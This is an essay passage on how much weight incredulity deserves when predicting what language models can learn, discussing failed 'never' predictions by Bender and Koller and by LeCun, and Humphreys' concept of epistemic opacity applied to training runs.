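### How much is incredulity worth?

If someone can't see how a model could learn something, that is some evidence that it can't, because when a model can learn something, people sometimes see how. The strength of this evidence depends on how often they do.

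Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a model can learn some task, and we ask someone whether they can see how it could. Assume this person never sees a way when none exists. If they miss the way in 80% of the cases where one exists, their answer "I can't see how" should lower our estimate only to 44%. If they miss it in 20% of those cases, the same answer should lower our estimate to 17%.

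The record suggests that expert intuition is fairly weak evidence about what machine learning can do. Experts who judged which of two research ideas had worked better did no better than chance, and forecasters expected far slower progress on math tests than occurred. An argument is much stronger when it identifies an obstacle, as the proofs about parity do, because others can then check whether the obstacle exists and whether there is a way around it.

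The opposite argument, that a model has a particular ability because its training was unimaginably large, is even weaker. Size would count as evidence only if runs that produce the ability tended to be larger than runs that don't. Sometimes they do, but we know this from measuring how abilities change with scale, and the measurements would be just as informative if the numbers were easy to picture. In the parity experiments, a model that received only final answers made no progress, while one that also received the intermediate steps solved the same task. Nobody could have predicted from the number of weight changes which run would succeed.

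### Two predictions of "never"

Some researchers have made their disbelief specific enough to test. In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning, because meaning connects words to something outside the text. In an appendix, they asked GPT-2 to continue the phrase "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they argued that no pure language model could solve the problem.

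The prediction about arithmetic was wrong. GPT-3, published the same year, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing a few examples in its prompt. The modular-addition network learned to add even though it received every number as an arbitrary symbol. In 2025, Tsilivis and colleagues trained small models to multiply five-digit numbers from written examples. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that year. This is a weaker test of the prediction because companies train such systems with reinforcement learning as well as text.

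Bender and Koller can still argue that none of these systems knows what "three" refers to. Their argument about meaning is similar to Searle's third premise, and correct sums don't refute it. The mistake was to expect that a system without a connection to real objects would also be unable to add. Text with many sums in it contains the structure of addition, and a model can learn that structure without any connection to the objects.

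Yann LeCun made a similar prediction about everyday physics in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman in January 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. GPT-4 answered such questions easily the next year. By then the interview was online, so a fair test has to change the details, for example by putting a cup on a tray on a cart.

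LeCun's premise was doubtful from the start, because although few people write down that objects move with tables, stories and instructions are full of things that travel on trays, carts and ships. Experiments with invented symbols avoid the problem of leaked answers, and in a 2026 study by He and colleagues, small transformers kept track of a rotating object by writing down each step. Success at such a narrow, tidy task doesn't show that text alone can teach a robot to carry a tray. LeCun's broader view, that learning from text is a poor way to acquire physical skills, could still be right even though his example fails.

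These two famous failures show that "the text doesn't contain this" is a claim about the data, which someone should check before drawing a conclusion from it. They don't show that every prediction of "never" is wrong, and people remember the failed ones better than the successful ones.

### Opaque to whom?

In his work on computer simulation, the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all of its relevant elements at that time. It is essentially opaque to them if they could never know all of those elements, given what kind of being they are. The same process can therefore be opaque to one person and clear to another.

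Karpathy's 200-line program updates each of its 4,192 weights 1,000 times, making about 4.2 million changes. A person who checked one change per second without stopping would finish in 49 days. At the same rate, checking the changes in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining would take about 18 billion years, longer than the age of the universe. No person could check every step of that run, but a second group of computers could repeat it and compare every step, given the same data, because DeepSeek's software reproduces its results exactly.

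A network can also become less opaque without changing. The modular-addition network was opaque to its makers when training ended, and much less so after they analyzed it.

Which details are relevant to a prediction depends on the question. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 350,000 times and we see none of the results. There are more than 10¹⁰⁵,⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, yet we can predict that the number of heads will be within 600 of 175,000, and we will be right about 96% of the time. We don't need to know the individual results because nearly all the possible sequences give almost the same total.

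But if the question is whether the number of heads is odd or even, every toss matters. Someone who has seen all but one of the results can still do no better than guess. Whether the answer is predictable therefore depends on the question, since the process and our ignorance of it are the same in both cases.

A model's final loss is much like the count of heads in many coin flips. It hardly depends on the exact number of updates, for example, so a forecaster can ignore most of what happens during training. An ability that depends on a few particular mechanisms may be more sensitive to the details. We can't tell from the number of steps which kind of question we are asking, but we can repeat a smaller run with different random starting weights and see whether the answer changes.
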